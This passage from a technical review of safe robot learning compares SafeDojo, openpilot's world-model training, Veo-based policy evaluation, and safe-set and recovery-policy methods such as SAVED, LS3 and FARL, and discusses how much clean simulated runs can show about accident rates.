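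Comparing SafeDojo with WMPO gives the best estimate of the constraint's effect, because WMPO also trains a separate policy for each task inside a video model, while WoVR trained one policy for each group of four tasks. On Level I, WMPO completed more tasks than the imitation policy but collided about as often. SafeDojo collided in 27% of episodes and WMPO in 36%. The two methods use different video models, so the constraint may not account for the whole difference.

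SafeDojo also needed fewer collisions during training than SafeVLA. Training one SafeVLA policy on a group of four tasks took 4,282 unsafe trajectories in the simulator. SafeDojo used 750 for the same group, less than a fifth as many.

AEGIS avoided collisions most often but completed the fewest tasks. Park, Hong and colleagues (2026) suggest a reason in *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models*. The filter chooses the safe action closest to the one the policy proposed, which can push the arm away from an obstacle without giving it a way around. The arm may then end up in a position the policy has not learned to handle. Their own filter adds a planned detour.

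In tests by Park and colleagues, which used a different VLA policy and ten episodes per task, AEGIS had a safe success rate of 47.2% and the detour filter 49.7%. AEGIS's poor results in the SafeDojo comparison may therefore be due largely to the policy it was correcting, so they don't show that training generally works better than filtering.

### The choice of starting weight

SafeDojo also tests versions of its method with parts removed or changed, all on one Level I task in which the robot moves a bowl to a plate. η starts at 0.3 unless the table gives another value.

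| Change | Success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| η stays fixed | 68% | 46% |
| No contact predictor | not reported | 38% |
| No constraint in the policy update | 40% | 34% |
| No reward for success | 3% | 3% |
| η starts at 0.1 | 46% | 38% |
| η starts at 0.2 | 74% | 58% |
| η starts at 0.6 | 36% | 26% |

Fixing the weight raised task success and lowered safe success, as expected if the adjustable weight trades some completed tasks for safety. However, safe success fell by only two points on a single task, which could easily be due to chance. The starting value of η made a much bigger difference, with safe success ranging from 26% to 58%. The formula for η helps explain this, because a cost 0.1 over the budget changes η by only 0.1 in 20 updates, so a run can end before the updates correct a poor starting value.

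Removing the constraint also reduced task success. The researchers explain that hitting an obstacle can block the arm, loosen its grip or move the target object. In DROPJ's version of Car Racing, by contrast, safer driving came with a lower return.

The researchers chose 0.2 as the starting value for SafeDojo. Without a simulator, this comparison would require running even the worst of these policies on the real robot. Rahtz and colleagues had the same problem when choosing a reward model. The bowl task is also one of the 16 in the benchmark, so the researchers ran part of the final test on a task they had already used to tune the method.

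### How errors build up over chunks

Every chunk after the first starts from frames that the video model generated. Suppose each chunk adds one millimetre to the apparent distance between the gripper and an obstacle. After 30 chunks the error is three centimetres, and after 64 it is more than six, so a movement that would hit the obstacle can look safe. Real errors may partly cancel out or reinforce one another. Distorted frames are unlike the model's training data, which makes the next prediction worse, and they may lead the policy to take actions it would not otherwise take.

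Jiang and colleagues measured this with a score for how different predicted frames look from the real ones, where 0 means identical. WoVR's average score was 0.047 for rollouts of 128 frames, 0.063 for 256 and 0.091 for 512. Training the policy adds another source of error, because the policy's actions gradually become less like those the video model learned from. As in offline reinforcement learning, training also favours behaviour whose success the model overestimates. In their experiments, success inside the video model kept rising while success in the test environment lagged.

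To reduce these errors, WoVR supplies the first real frame of the episode as a fixed reference for every chunk. It also starts some rollouts from recorded frames just before the point where the policy typically fails, so the model has fewer chunks to predict before that point. Partway through training, it also runs the improved policy in the environment and retrains the video model on the new recordings. On two groups of tasks, WoVR reached 82.5% success with 1,500 recordings of the original policy and 1,000 of the improved one, compared with 77.5% with 2,500 recordings of the original policy alone.

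In October, *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to longer tasks. It divides a task into stages and trains on short rollouts that start from states recorded at the beginning of each stage. On a real robot, success at packaging a phone in four stages rose from 30% to 75%. Such methods require someone to record the critical moments, and WoVR's retraining also requires running a half-trained policy in the real environment. Recordings made to improve collision prediction would probably include some collisions.

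SafeDojo uses a simpler measure, freezing the input frames in 5% of the video model's training examples so that the model learns to tolerate faulty input. It does not retrain the model as the policy changes. On the Level I tasks that require moving two objects in turn, SafeDojo had a success rate of 45% and a safe success rate of 34%, both the same as for the imitation policy it started from. The contact predictor was also least accurate on these tasks. Given one random step with contact and one without, it assigned the higher probability to the contact step 91% of the time, compared with 97% for the best group of tasks. Accumulated error is a likely cause, although longer tasks are also harder in other ways.

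A policy with a low predicted cost can still be unsafe. On the bowl task, the average predicted cost was 0.101, about half the budget, but the robot hit the obstacle in 28% of test episodes. Those collisions lasted about 31 steps on average. If each had lasted at least 16 steps, a perfect contact predictor would have given an average cost of about 0.28, over the budget. The researchers acknowledge that meeting the budget in imagination does not show that the policy meets its safety constraint in deployment.

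### Five tasks on real robots

The researchers also tested SafeDojo on five tasks with real robot arms, including putting bread in a toaster and stacking blocks with two arms. In every trial, a box stood in the arm's path. Each method had ten trials per task, or 50 in total.

| Method | Successes | Safe successes |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 10 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| AEGIS | 9 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
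| SafeVLA | 20 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| WMPO | 26 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| WoVR | 33 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| SafeDojo | 38 of 50 | 35 of 50 |

SafeDojo had a success rate of 76% and a safe success rate of 70%. WoVR succeeded slightly less often, but it hit the box in two-thirds of its successful trials, while SafeDojo hit it in three of 38. These trials are much stronger evidence than the simulated results that the constraint works.

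With only 50 trials, the 95% confidence interval for SafeDojo's safe success rate is wide, from about 56% to 81%. The results also don't show how many of its 12 failed trials involved contact with the box, so the number of deployment-time violations could be anywhere from 3 to 15.

### Where the collisions came from

SafeDojo avoids collisions while training its policy, but it needs recordings of collisions beforehand. For each of the four groups of SafeLIBERO tasks, the researchers used 1,500 trajectories, half of them with collisions. All 3,000 collisions happened in the SafeLIBERO simulator, which automatically recorded whether the robot touched an obstacle at each step. To adapt the method to the real robots, the researchers mixed these simulated data with 50 collision-free demonstrations per task. They collected no unsafe trajectories on the real robots.

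The real-world part of the training data was therefore free of violations. But the method still relied on an existing simulator with a similar arm and similar tasks. The study does not test training on the collision-free demonstrations alone. The contact predictor would then have no examples of contact, and it could fit its training data perfectly by giving every action a contact probability of zero. The video model would probably perform poorly too, as WMPO's did before it was trained on failed attempts.

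Rahtz and colleagues' agents avoided the edge without any recorded falls, probably because people had marked the approach to it as bad. SafeDojo's labels record only whether contact occurred, so a gripper one millimetre from a glass gets the same label as one a metre away. Labelling near misses as dangerous might allow a similar predictor to learn from careful demonstrations. The labels also don't record a collision's force, so a light touch counts the same as a hard blow.

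Simulated collisions are harmless, and the simulator can label them without human work, but their value depends on how well they match real ones. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), which introduces another benchmark for VLA policies, points out that simulation cannot fully reproduce real contact, hardware delays or unpredictable human behaviour. These gaps may matter little for SafeDojo's tasks, since whether an arm will touch a box depends mostly on their shapes and positions. They would matter more if safety depended on what happens after contact, such as whether a glass breaks, or on how a person nearby moves.

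## How closely learned simulators match reality: driving and robot testing

SafeDojo's policy met its collision budget in generated video but still hit obstacles in tests. Two projects with real hardware help show how closely success in a learned simulator matches success in reality. The company comma.ai trains driving software in a simulator learned from recorded driving, then ships the software to customers. Google DeepMind uses a video model to test robot policies, and has compared the model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials.

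### Why a copied driver drifts out of the lane

comma.ai sells a device that people install in their own cars. Its software, openpilot, steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver stays ready to take over. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, explain why they could not train it by imitation alone.

A cloned policy learns from recorded video in which the next frame always shows the result of the human driver's steering, so it never sees the effects of its own errors until it drives on the road. At 30 metres per second, a car heading half a degree off course moves sideways by 26 cm every second, so with 90 cm to spare it reaches the edge of the lane in about three and a half seconds. Human drivers correct such errors long before that, so the recordings contain few examples of a car heading out of its lane and coming back. In an earlier test by comma.ai,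 a policy trained only by imitation did not recover from its mistakes and slowly drifted away from the intended path.

DAgger would supply the missing corrections, but the half-trained policy would have to drift on a real road, so comma.ai let it drift in simulation instead. The company's first simulator was *reprojective*, meaning it estimated the distance to everything in a recorded frame and redrew the scene from a slightly different position. This worked only for small shifts, typically less than four metres. Other cars stayed on their recorded paths even if the simulated car swerved towards them, and the simulator rendered reflections and night-time lighting incorrectly.

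Some distortions in the redrawn images also depended on how far the simulated car was from the recorded position, so the policy could use them instead of the road to determine which way to steer. Real camera images have no such distortions, so a policy that relies on them fails outside the simulator.

### Recoveries that nobody drove

Goff and colleagues replaced the redrawn images with video from a world model. The model also outputs the path the car should take, which the policy has to learn. Because the world model learned these paths from human driving, it initially had the same weakness as the cloned policy. It had no good examples of how to return when the researchers moved the simulated car off its path.

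Their solution, *future anchoring*, is to also give the world model some frames from later in the recording. These frames show where the human driver ended up, so the model has to generate images and a path that connect the car's current position to that point. If the researchers push the car half a metre to the left, the anchored model steers it back.

The policy then trains on imagined rollouts. As the policy steers, the world model generates what the cameras would see, and the policy learns to match the path the world model outputs, without access to the future frames. This is close to DAgger, with the world model as the expert. The car leaves its path only in generated video, so nobody has to drive off course on a real road to provide recovery examples. The underlying recordings come from customers' cars, which fits Rahtz and colleagues' suggestion of recording people at tasks they already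 do.

However, anchoring probably makes the simulator worse at detecting crashes. Each recording that continues normally supplies a safe end point, and the anchor may pull the scene back towards it even after the policy makes an error that would have caused a crash. This helps teach recovery, but it can hide the crash from a developer testing the policy.

### From generated video to the road

comma.ai introduced the world model in two stages. In *openpilot 0.10*, released in 2025, it supplied the paths and replaced hand-coded MPC planners, but the training video still came from the reprojective simulator. In *openpilot 0.11*, released in 2026, it supplied both. The company believes this was the first robotic agent trained entirely in a learned simulator to reach real users.

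The newer world model has two billion parameters and was trained on 2.5 million minutes of driving, or nearly five years. It receives two seconds of past video and one second of future video, and simulates up to seven seconds. During rollouts, the developers add random delays and errors to steering and braking so that the policy learns to handle cars that respond imperfectly. According to *openpilot 0.10.3*, they had to start each rollout without this noise before they could train in the world model.

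The main improvement was in choosing a speed. The reprojective simulator could not show large changes of speed, so earlier policies had few examples of accelerating or slowing to a sensible speed and did not do so reliably on motorways. The developers started the new policy at different speeds on an empty simulated motorway and found that it settled on an appropriate speed much more confidently. They also tested the simulator by commanding the car to move sideways or change speed, then using another network to estimate from the generated video how far it had moved. This checks whether the video follows the controls, but not whether other drivers behave realistically.

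Part of comma.ai's evidence from the road is that the learned speed control became more popular among users of the test version than openpilot's conventional adaptive cruise control. This suggests the skill carried over from generated video well enough for drivers to prefer it. Its popularity is poor evidence about accidents, because drivers may choose a mode for comfort and can take over before a mistake becomes a crash.

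In September 2026, the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into about 30,000 comma.ai devices. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports that the cars had hit stopped or slow vehicles in their own lane. These crashes do not show the learned simulator was at fault. In one of the two fatal crashes, the device appears to have been running third-party software. Driver-assistance systems in general have also long had trouble with stationary vehicles, as IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), a Chinese news report, points out. But the crashes do illustrate why usage figures can't establish safety, because thousands of drivers can be happy with a system that fails in a situation most of them never meet.

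comma.ai also argues that a policy won't exploit flaws in a learned simulator as long as the policy is the smaller of the two networks. This seems too optimistic, since even a small network can exploit a flaw that is easy to detect. comma.ai's policy does have less incentive to exploit errors than WoVR's, because it learns to match a suggested path instead of searching for the highest score.

Other carmakers train in similar simulators. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that a driving policy had fewer collisions after practising by reinforcement learning with a world model. But the comparison was also made in simulation, so it doesn't show whether the policy would have fewer collisions on the road.

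### Testing robots in generated video

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compares simulation with reality more directly by running the same policies in generated video and on real robots. The researchers further trained Veo 2, a general video generator, on robot recordings until it could predict the video that follows from a series of arm positions. The model generates views from four cameras at once, including one on each wrist of a two-armed robot. The policy responds to the generated images as it would to real ones. After eight seconds, a person watches the result and judges whether the robot completed the task.

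The main test used eight versions of a policy on five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. The researchers varied the objects' positions, the clutter on the table and the wording of the instructions, which sometimes contained spelling mistakes or were in another language. This gave 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately. Its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones but rose and fell with them.

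The researchers then tested unfamiliar scenes. They used an image generator to add a coloured cloth, a small soft toy, a large soft toy or a new object for the robot to handle to the first frame. They also built matching scenes with real props and ran five of the policies in them. For the policy that had done best in the main test, the simulator predicted that the toys would affect success least, the cloth more and the new object most. The real results broadly matched the predictions. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, though four kinds of change are too few for a precise estimate. The predicted rates were again too low.

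The simulator was less useful for comparing policies on new objects, because all the policies did badly. But the videos helped explain the failures. In one, a robot told to put a pink brush in a bowl reached for a banana, which was more familiar.

### A correct ranking with the wrong failure rate

Choromanski and colleagues measured ranking errors with a score called *mean maximum rank violation*. For each policy, they took all the pairs it forms with other policies that the simulator ranked in the wrong order, and found the largest real difference in success rate among them. The score is the average of these differences over all policies, and a perfect ranking scores zero. The score for the four kinds of change was 0.06, so that ordering was close but not perfect.

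The following example, with invented numbers, shows how a simulator can rank policies correctly and still give the wrong success rates:

| Policy | Real success | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 66% |
| B | 65% | 45% | 78% |
| C | 50% | 30% | 50% |

Simulator 1 has a perfect ranking score and a perfect correlation with reality, but it predicts that policy A will fail 40% of the time, twice the real rate. Simulator 2's success rates are closer to the real ones, but it ranks A and B in the wrong order, so its ranking score is (0.15 + 0.15 + 0)/3 = 0.10.

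A developer choosing which version of a policy to keep only needs to know how the versions rank. The ranking alone is valuable, because Rahtz and colleagues had to make such choices by running agents in the arena itself.

Estimating a failure rate requires more. If the simulator's error is constant, a few real trials are enough to measure and correct it. For example, adding 20 points to every prediction would fix Simulator 1. But the error may change with the policy or the task. Choromanski and colleagues found that their simulator still had difficulty with contact, particularly with small objects, so a correction measured on large objects might not work for small ones. A limited number of real trials also leaves the real rate uncertain. If a policy succeeds in 40 of 80 trials, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 61%.

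Other learned simulators, such as the one Xu and colleagues tested, underestimate how often a policy succeeds, but they can still make it look safer than it is. For example, if the simulated gripper fails to pick up a knife, the video can't show what the robot would have done while holding it.

### Finding dangers and missing them

Choromanski and colleagues also used the simulator to search for dangerous behaviour, a practice called *red teaming*. They generated table-top scenes that contained a hazard, such as a knife or a person's hand. A language model kept only scenes where the danger depended on both the picture and the instruction, and where something was ambiguous, such as which of two bottles to pick up. The researchers left out plainly dangerous requests, such as pouring bleach onto an electronic device, because a separate safety check could reject those without a simulation.

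In one generated video, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and the gripper touched a person's hand on its way to the block. In another, the robot closed a laptop while scissors were lying on it, which could have broken the screen. The researchers recreated both scenes with props, and the real robot behaved the same way.

An inaccurate simulator can still work fairly well for this purpose. A false alarm wastes only the time spent checking it, while a single confirmed case proves that the policy can behave dangerously. Concluding that a policy is safe because no danger appeared is much harder to justify. The confirmed examples do not measure how many real dangers the simulator missed, and it had faults that could hide some. In one video, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. The eight-second limit also excludes any accident that takes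 longer to develop.

### What 300 clean runs can rule out

Even a perfect simulator needs a large number of runs to rule out rare accidents. If each run has a probability p of an accident, the probability of no accidents in n independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level is the one for which this probability is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

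The approximation, known as the *rule of three*, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended that surgeons use it for samples of more than 30 to avoid reading too much into a complication rate of zero.

| Runs without an accident | Highest plausible accident rate |
|---|---|
| 80 | about 4% |
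| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

After 300 clean runs, the robot could still have an accident in one of every 100 runs, or about one a day if it did 100 tasks a day.

A learned simulator makes large numbers of test runs practical. To show that a car crashes less than once in 10 million miles, a developer needs 30 million miles without a crash, which is 500,000 hours of driving at 60 miles per hour. The world model in openpilot 0.11 generates 12.2 frames a second on each graphics processor, and its video runs at five frames a second, so each processor simulates driving at 2.4 times normal speed. A thousand processors could cover the distance in about nine days.

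However, the runs must be independent and must resemble the situations that the car will actually meet. A million variations on one empty motorway provide no evidence about a police car parked in the left lane. The simulator must also show an accident whenever one would really happen. If it shows only a fraction s of them, the limit rises to

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n\,s}.$$

With s = 0.5, 300 clean runs allow for an accident rate of up to 2% instead of 1%. This value is realistic for some models. By human judgement, Xu and colleagues' model showed only 7 of 15 real failures, so s was about 0.47. If the simulator never shows a certain kind of accident, s is zero for that kind, and clean runs give no evidence of how often it happens, however many there are.

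Measuring s requires comparing simulated accidents with real ones, which developers are trying to avoid. Rare kinds of accidents may have almost no recorded examples. Developers can stage some accidents with props, as Choromanski and colleagues did with the scissors and the laptop, but only if someone has already thought of the danger.

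## Practising on a real robot while staying close to demonstrated success

A learned simulator can fail to predict an accident, and the error will go unnoticed until someone compares its predictions with reality. Practice on a real robot provides that comparison at every step, because each action produces a recording of what followed. But the robot may do damage while it practises, even if it was first trained on recordings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a policy that starts collecting new data has to meet the same safety requirements as any other controller running in the real world.

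One way to limit the damage is to let the robot try something new only when its world model predicts that it can return to a state from which it has already completed the task. These states form the *safe set*, called safe because the robot can avoid trouble there by finishing the task as it did before.

### Planning a way back

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations (SAVED)*, built this rule into a planner. SAVED suits repetitive jobs such as assembly or suturing, where the robot always starts from nearly the same place and has a fixed goal. People supply successful demonstrations, which may be slow, and a test for whether a state is allowed, so SAVED doesn't have to infer which states are allowed from what demonstrators avoid. Its only feedback on the task is a penalty of 1 for every step spent away from the goal.

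The safe set starts out as all the states in the demonstrations. A real robot never returns to exactly the same state, so SAVED also accepts any state within a distance α of one in the set. Five networks fitted to the demonstrations predict the results of actions, and the robot plans by MPC. A sequence of H actions is acceptable only if it meets two conditions:

1. In every simulated run, the final state lies in the safe set.
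2. In at least a fraction β of the simulated runs, every state along the way is allowed.

The planner picks the acceptable sequence with the fewest expected steps to finish the task, including an estimate of those still needed after the plan ends. The robot can explore because states in the middle of the plan may lie outside the safe set. If the run succeeds, SAVED adds the run's states to the set.

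Suppose that demonstrators steer a gripper around an obstacle with 10 cm to spare, and that a plan is long enough to stray about 2 cm from the set and return:

```
demonstrations keep 10 cm away         → set covers 10 cm
run 1 cuts in to 8 cm, reaches goal    → set covers 8 to 10 cm
run 2 cuts in to 6 cm, reaches goal    → set covers 6 to 10 cm
run 3 cuts in to 4 cm, misses goal     → set still covers 6 to 10 cm
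```

In four simulated navigation tasks, three of them with obstacles, SAVED never violated a constraint. Thananjeyan and colleagues then used it to speed up knot-tying on a da Vinci surgical robot. They programmed 100 slow demonstrations by hand, and SAVED learned the part in which one arm wraps the thread around the other. The arm had to stay within 1 cm of the demonstrated path. Fifty practice runs took about an hour, and over 75% of them succeeded. The finished controller tied the knot in all 20 test runs, in about 22 steps compared with 34 in the demonstrations.

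The arm occasionally broke the 1 cm limit during practice. The researchers had set β to 0.8, so the planner accepted plans that broke the limit in up to 20% of simulated runs. They found some risk useful because the permitted path was narrow.

Returning to familiar states does not guarantee that the robot does what its designers want. When the same robot had to trace a figure of eight, it took a shortcut to the goal where the two loops cross. The researchers had to split the figure into two segments and train on each separately.

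### Recognising safe states in images

SAVED's distance test works when a few numbers describe the state, but it works poorly on camera images, where a shadow can change thousands of pixels. *LS3* (Latent Space Safe Sets; Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) replaced the test with a safe-set classifier. As in Car Racing, an encoder compresses each image into 32 numbers and a world model predicts the next ones. The classifier then estimates whether the robot could complete the task from the predicted state.

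The simplest way to train this classifier is to label states from successful runs 1 and all others 0. However, a run can go well for 40 steps and then fail, and this labelling would count the first 40 steps against the states they passed through. LS3 instead trains the classifier f towards the target

$$f(s_t) \leftarrow \max\{\mathbb{1}_S(s_t),\; \gamma f(s_{t+1})\},$$

where $\mathbb{1}_S(s_t)$ is 1 if the state belongs to a successful run and 0 otherwise, and γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a failed run passes through three states, the last of which looks so much like a successful run that the classifier gives it a 1. The state before it then gets a target of 0.9, and the one before that 0.81. When the researchers used the simple labels instead, LS3 did much worse on the hardest of their simulated tasks.

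A separate constraint classifier estimates how likely each predicted state is to break a rule. It learns from examples of violations, so the recordings must include some. The planner requires every plan to end in the safe set and rejects plans in which any state has more than a 20% estimated chance of a violation.

If no plan leads back to the safe set, LS3 multiplies the classifier's threshold by 0.8 and searches again, so a threshold of 0.8 drops to 0.64, then to 0.51. This keeps the robot moving, but it weakens the requirement when the search finds no convincing way back.

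Wilcox and colleagues tested LS3 in simulation on steering a dot past an obstacle, guiding a jointed arm around a forbidden zone, and pushing three blocks forward without knocking them off a table. They compared it with a version without the safe set and with SACfD, which first copies the demonstrations and then learns by trial and error with a penalty for violations. The table shows what share of practice runs succeeded and what share contained a violation.

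| Task | LS3: success / violation | No safe set: success / violation | SACfD: success / violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a dot | 98.8% / 0.5% | 81.8% / 1.9% | 0% / 0.6% |
| Guiding an arm | 87.0% / 10.2% | 73.6% / 24.7% | 50.2% / 14.6% |
| Pushing blocks | 64.8% / 10.7% | 36.6% / 12.2% | 42.5% / 3.3% |

The safe set clearly reduced violations on the arm task, but on the pushing task it mainly helped the robot succeed. SACfD had fewer violations there than LS3. The researchers say this is because SACfD succeeded less often and so spent less time near danger. That can't be the whole reason, because SACfD had about 13 successes per violation and LS3 had only six.

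LS3 learned each task within about 250 practice runs. At the rates in the table, those runs would include about one violation on the first task, 26 on the second and 27 on the third. Before practice began, the researchers also collected 50 trajectories for each of the first two tasks that deliberately included violations. Nearly all the training-time violations on the first task therefore came from these recordings.

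The researchers tested LS3 on a physical da Vinci robot, which had to guide a cable past an obstacle. The demonstrator took a wide detour in 420 successful runs, and the researchers added 150 runs that ended in random movement. Over three training runs, LS3 learned a faster route than the demonstrator's. It also violated constraints less often than the comparison methods, which failed to learn the task. The paper shows the violation rates only as a graph.

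These results show that real practice can teach a robot things that recordings alone don't. The robot can find a better route than any demonstrator took. LS3 also retrains its world model and classifiers after every few runs, so it can correct mistakes. If the world model predicts that a cable will slide past an obstacle and the cable catches instead, the next version learns from the recording of that run. But the correction comes only after the cable has caught, so this method suits dangers that the robot can meet a few times without serious harm.

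### Better routes outside the safe set

A tight safe set can prevent the robot from finding a better route. Suppose every demonstrator walks around the left side of a building, although the right side is shorter. The trip takes 50 steps, and the robot plans five steps ahead. Any plan that heads right ends in unfamiliar territory, so the planner rejects it. Gradually expanding the safe set may not help, because the building separates the two routes and no series of small, successful changes leads from one to the other.

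One of SAVED's navigation tasks had a similar layout, with a narrow channel through a large obstacle. Thananjeyan and colleagues expected it to be difficult because SAVED limits how much a path can change from one run to the next. A planner without a safe set found a better path, but it received the distance to the goal at every step, which SAVED did not. In a simulated task of picking up and placing a block, with nothing to avoid, two ordinary learners eventually completed the task faster than SAVED, but they had 10,000 runs to learn it, whereas SAVED learned within a few hundred.

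The designer can loosen the restriction by accepting states further from past successes or by planning further ahead. SAVED could barely explore and often made no progress when α was too small, but it entered unsafe regions early in training when α was too large. Similarly, LS3 could not find substantially new routes with one-step plans, while long plans strayed too far and suffered from errors in the world model. Three steps worked best on the pushing task.

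A safe set can also shrink until the agent stops moving. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, Quessy, Richardson and East (2025) repeated LS3's procedure with different numbers of demonstrations. Moving a dot around a block required at least 125 demonstrations, and getting it through a narrow passage at least 50. When the agent had to control the dot's acceleration instead of its speed, none of the numbers they tried was enough.

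With few demonstrations, the first practice runs often fail. Each failure gives the classifier more examples of states outside the safe set, so the planner accepts fewer plans and the agent has fewer chances to succeed. After 50 updates, the safe set had almost disappeared and the agent stayed at its starting point. SAVED is less prone to this shrinkage because a failed run doesn't change its safe set.

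Quessy and colleagues propose a remedy called *optimistic forgetting*, which discards the last 25 practice runs if the agent did badly in them. With it, the agent needed only 25 demonstrations for the first task and learned the acceleration task with 125. However, the discarded runs may include collisions. The agent trains on these runs before they are discarded, but later updates don't use them, so it could forget a danger, as Saunders and colleagues' unblocked Pong agents did.

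A safe set can also be enlarged without sending the robot anywhere new. *To Do or Not to Do* (Ahmed, Akash and Begum, 2026) generates images of what a robot's camera would see from positions near the demonstrated ones. Its safe set includes the positions from which the goal is visible and the policy's vision network recognises it. After training, a recovery controller steers the robot back whenever it is about to leave this set. In 20 trials on a real arm, this raised one policy's success rate from 55% to 85%. But "safe" here means that the policy is likely to succeed, so the set doesn't identify actions that could cause damage.

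### Handing control to a recovery policy

A robot can explore more freely if it has a reliable way to back out of danger. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses a second policy, the *recovery policy*, for this. The task policy learns to earn reward, while a network trained on recorded violations estimates the risk of each action the task policy proposes. If the risk exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. The latent safety filters described earlier also replace dangerous actions, but here the task policy learns at the same time.

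Suppose the task policy proposes "forward" but the recovery policy moves the robot back. If the recording shows only the backward movement, the task policy never learns what happens when it proposes "forward" and may keep proposing it. Recovery RL therefore records the proposed action together with the actual result. Without this relabelling, the simulated robot rarely managed to pull a block from between others.

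The method was better at predicting accidents than at preventing them. In most of the test tasks, the recovery policy had already taken over when a violation occurred. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that these predictions could also be used to call a person.

*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) adapts this scheme to robots that have already learned a task from demonstrations. Its method, FARL, uses three kinds of recording. Task demonstrations show the job done successfully and train the task policy. Recovery demonstrations show how to get out of a situation that is close to failure and train the recovery policy. Failure demonstrations show accidents that a person would have to put right. The world model learns from the task and failure demonstrations to predict whether the task policy is heading for an accident.

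Before each action, the world model imagines the task policy continuing for H steps and adds up the predicted probabilities of a violation, giving later steps less weight:

$$C_H = \sum_{i=0}^{H} \gamma^i\, P(\text{violation at step } t+i).$$

For example, suppose γ is 0.9, H is 3, the threshold is 0.5 and the predicted probabilities are 0, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.6. Then C_H is 0.045 + 0.162 + 0.437, or about 0.64, so the recovery policy would take over. With probabilities of 0, 0, 0 and 0.1, C_H would be only 0.07 and the task policy would continue.

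FARL's rule is looser than LS3's. LS3 checks whether the robot can get back to a past success, so it tends to reject unfamiliar states. FARL checks only whether the world model predicts a failure, and the model may miss a failure because no demonstration resembles it.

FARL also keeps the world model and the recovery policy fixed during practice. The researchers had little failure data for training the recovery policy further, and they found that leaving it unchanged made exploration safer. Real practice therefore improves the task policy but does not correct the world model, which gives the warnings. As the task policy learns new behaviour, it may reach situations that the world model was not trained on.

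### Fewer failures during fine-tuning

Li and colleagues first tested FARL on four simulated tasks, each with a million steps of practice. On average, FARL had 43.6% fewer failed episodes than Uni-O4, the same training method without the protection. They also replaced FARL's world model with Recovery RL's simpler risk network, and FARL's recovery policy with a planner that searched for safe actions. The table shows the number of failed episodes.

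| Task | FARL | Simpler risk network | Planner for recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a puck within a boundary | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
| Kick a ball within a boundary | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Push a fragile object around a wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Push an object past a vase | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

Looking ahead with a world model helped most with the rolling ball, which is hard to predict and stop. FARL's results on the vase task varied so much between training runs that its lead could be due to chance. FARL also still causes far too many failures for a real workplace, since it would have broken 3,393 fragile objects in the third task.

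Constrained reinforcement learning was a poor alternative to FARL for these pre-trained robots. When the researchers fine-tuned the same starting policy with three standard constrained algorithms, the best finished the puck task with an average return of 421, compared with 4,594 for FARL. The researchers suspect that these algorithms change the policy so much that it loses what it learned from the demonstrations.

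FARL then trained on a real Franka arm for 50 episodes on each of three tasks: pushing an object around a wall, pushing an object past a moving decorative flower, and kicking a ball across uneven turf without letting it roll out of bounds. It had 73.1% fewer failures on average than Uni-O4. The paper's graph shows failing steps, so one long contact with the wall may count several times, and the number of separate accidents may have fallen by a different amount.

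| Real task | Uni-O4 return, before → after | FARL return, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Push around a wall | 343 → 369 | 350 → 364 |
| Push past a moving flower | 263 → 308 | 321 → 385 |
| Kick a ball | 513 → 616 | 579 → 639 |

FARL's reported 11.3% performance gain is its average improvement over its own starting point. Uni-O4 improved by about 15% by the same measure. FARL finished ahead on two of the three tasks, but it had started ahead on all three. Li and colleagues state on the project page that both methods began with the same pre-trained policy, so FARL's early lead may come from the recovery policy's help or from chance. The results support the claim that FARL made practice safer without making the robot much worse at its task, but they are weak evidence that it made the robot learn more.

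Li and colleagues also present a theorem that replacing risky actions improves learning, assuming that the recovery policy nearly always chooses a safe action and that safe actions yield more reward on average than risky ones. The second assumption is reasonable when a collision ends the task, but it fails when the quickest route passes close to an obstacle. In that case, a cautious recovery policy can keep the robot from ever learning the better route, as a tight safe set does.

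### The price of failure demonstrations

The 73.1% figure covers only the 50 practice episodes. Before practice, operators steered the arm by remote control into the kinds of failure it was likely to meet, and those failures also count as training-time violations. Collecting all three kinds of demonstration took only 30 to 60 minutes per task.

Suppose an unprotected robot would fail 40 times in 50 episodes. A reduction of 73.1% would leave about 11 failures. But if operators staged 40 failures to achieve this, the total would be 51, more than without protection. Staging failures is worthwhile only if practice lasts longer, if later tasks can reuse the staged failures, or if they do less harm than the accidents they prevent. The last condition is often easy to meet. In the wall task, the object was only "assumed to be fragile", so operators could push it into the wall without breaking anything.

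The choice of failures also matters. FARL's demonstrations imitate the mistakes the policy would make during practice. Xu and colleagues, whose video model had predicted success after real failures, compared the policy's own mistakes with failures made by altering the actions in successful demonstrations. With equal numbers of failures per task, the altered demonstrations led to a gap of 0.124 between the values given to successes and failures, compared with 0.014 for the policy's own mistakes. This may be because an altered demonstration shows the model which change turned a success into a failure.

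Even with these recordings, the models wrongly predicted success for an average of 38% of the 484 simulated failures kept out of training, down from 80%. A recovery policy that relied on these predictions would often get no warning.

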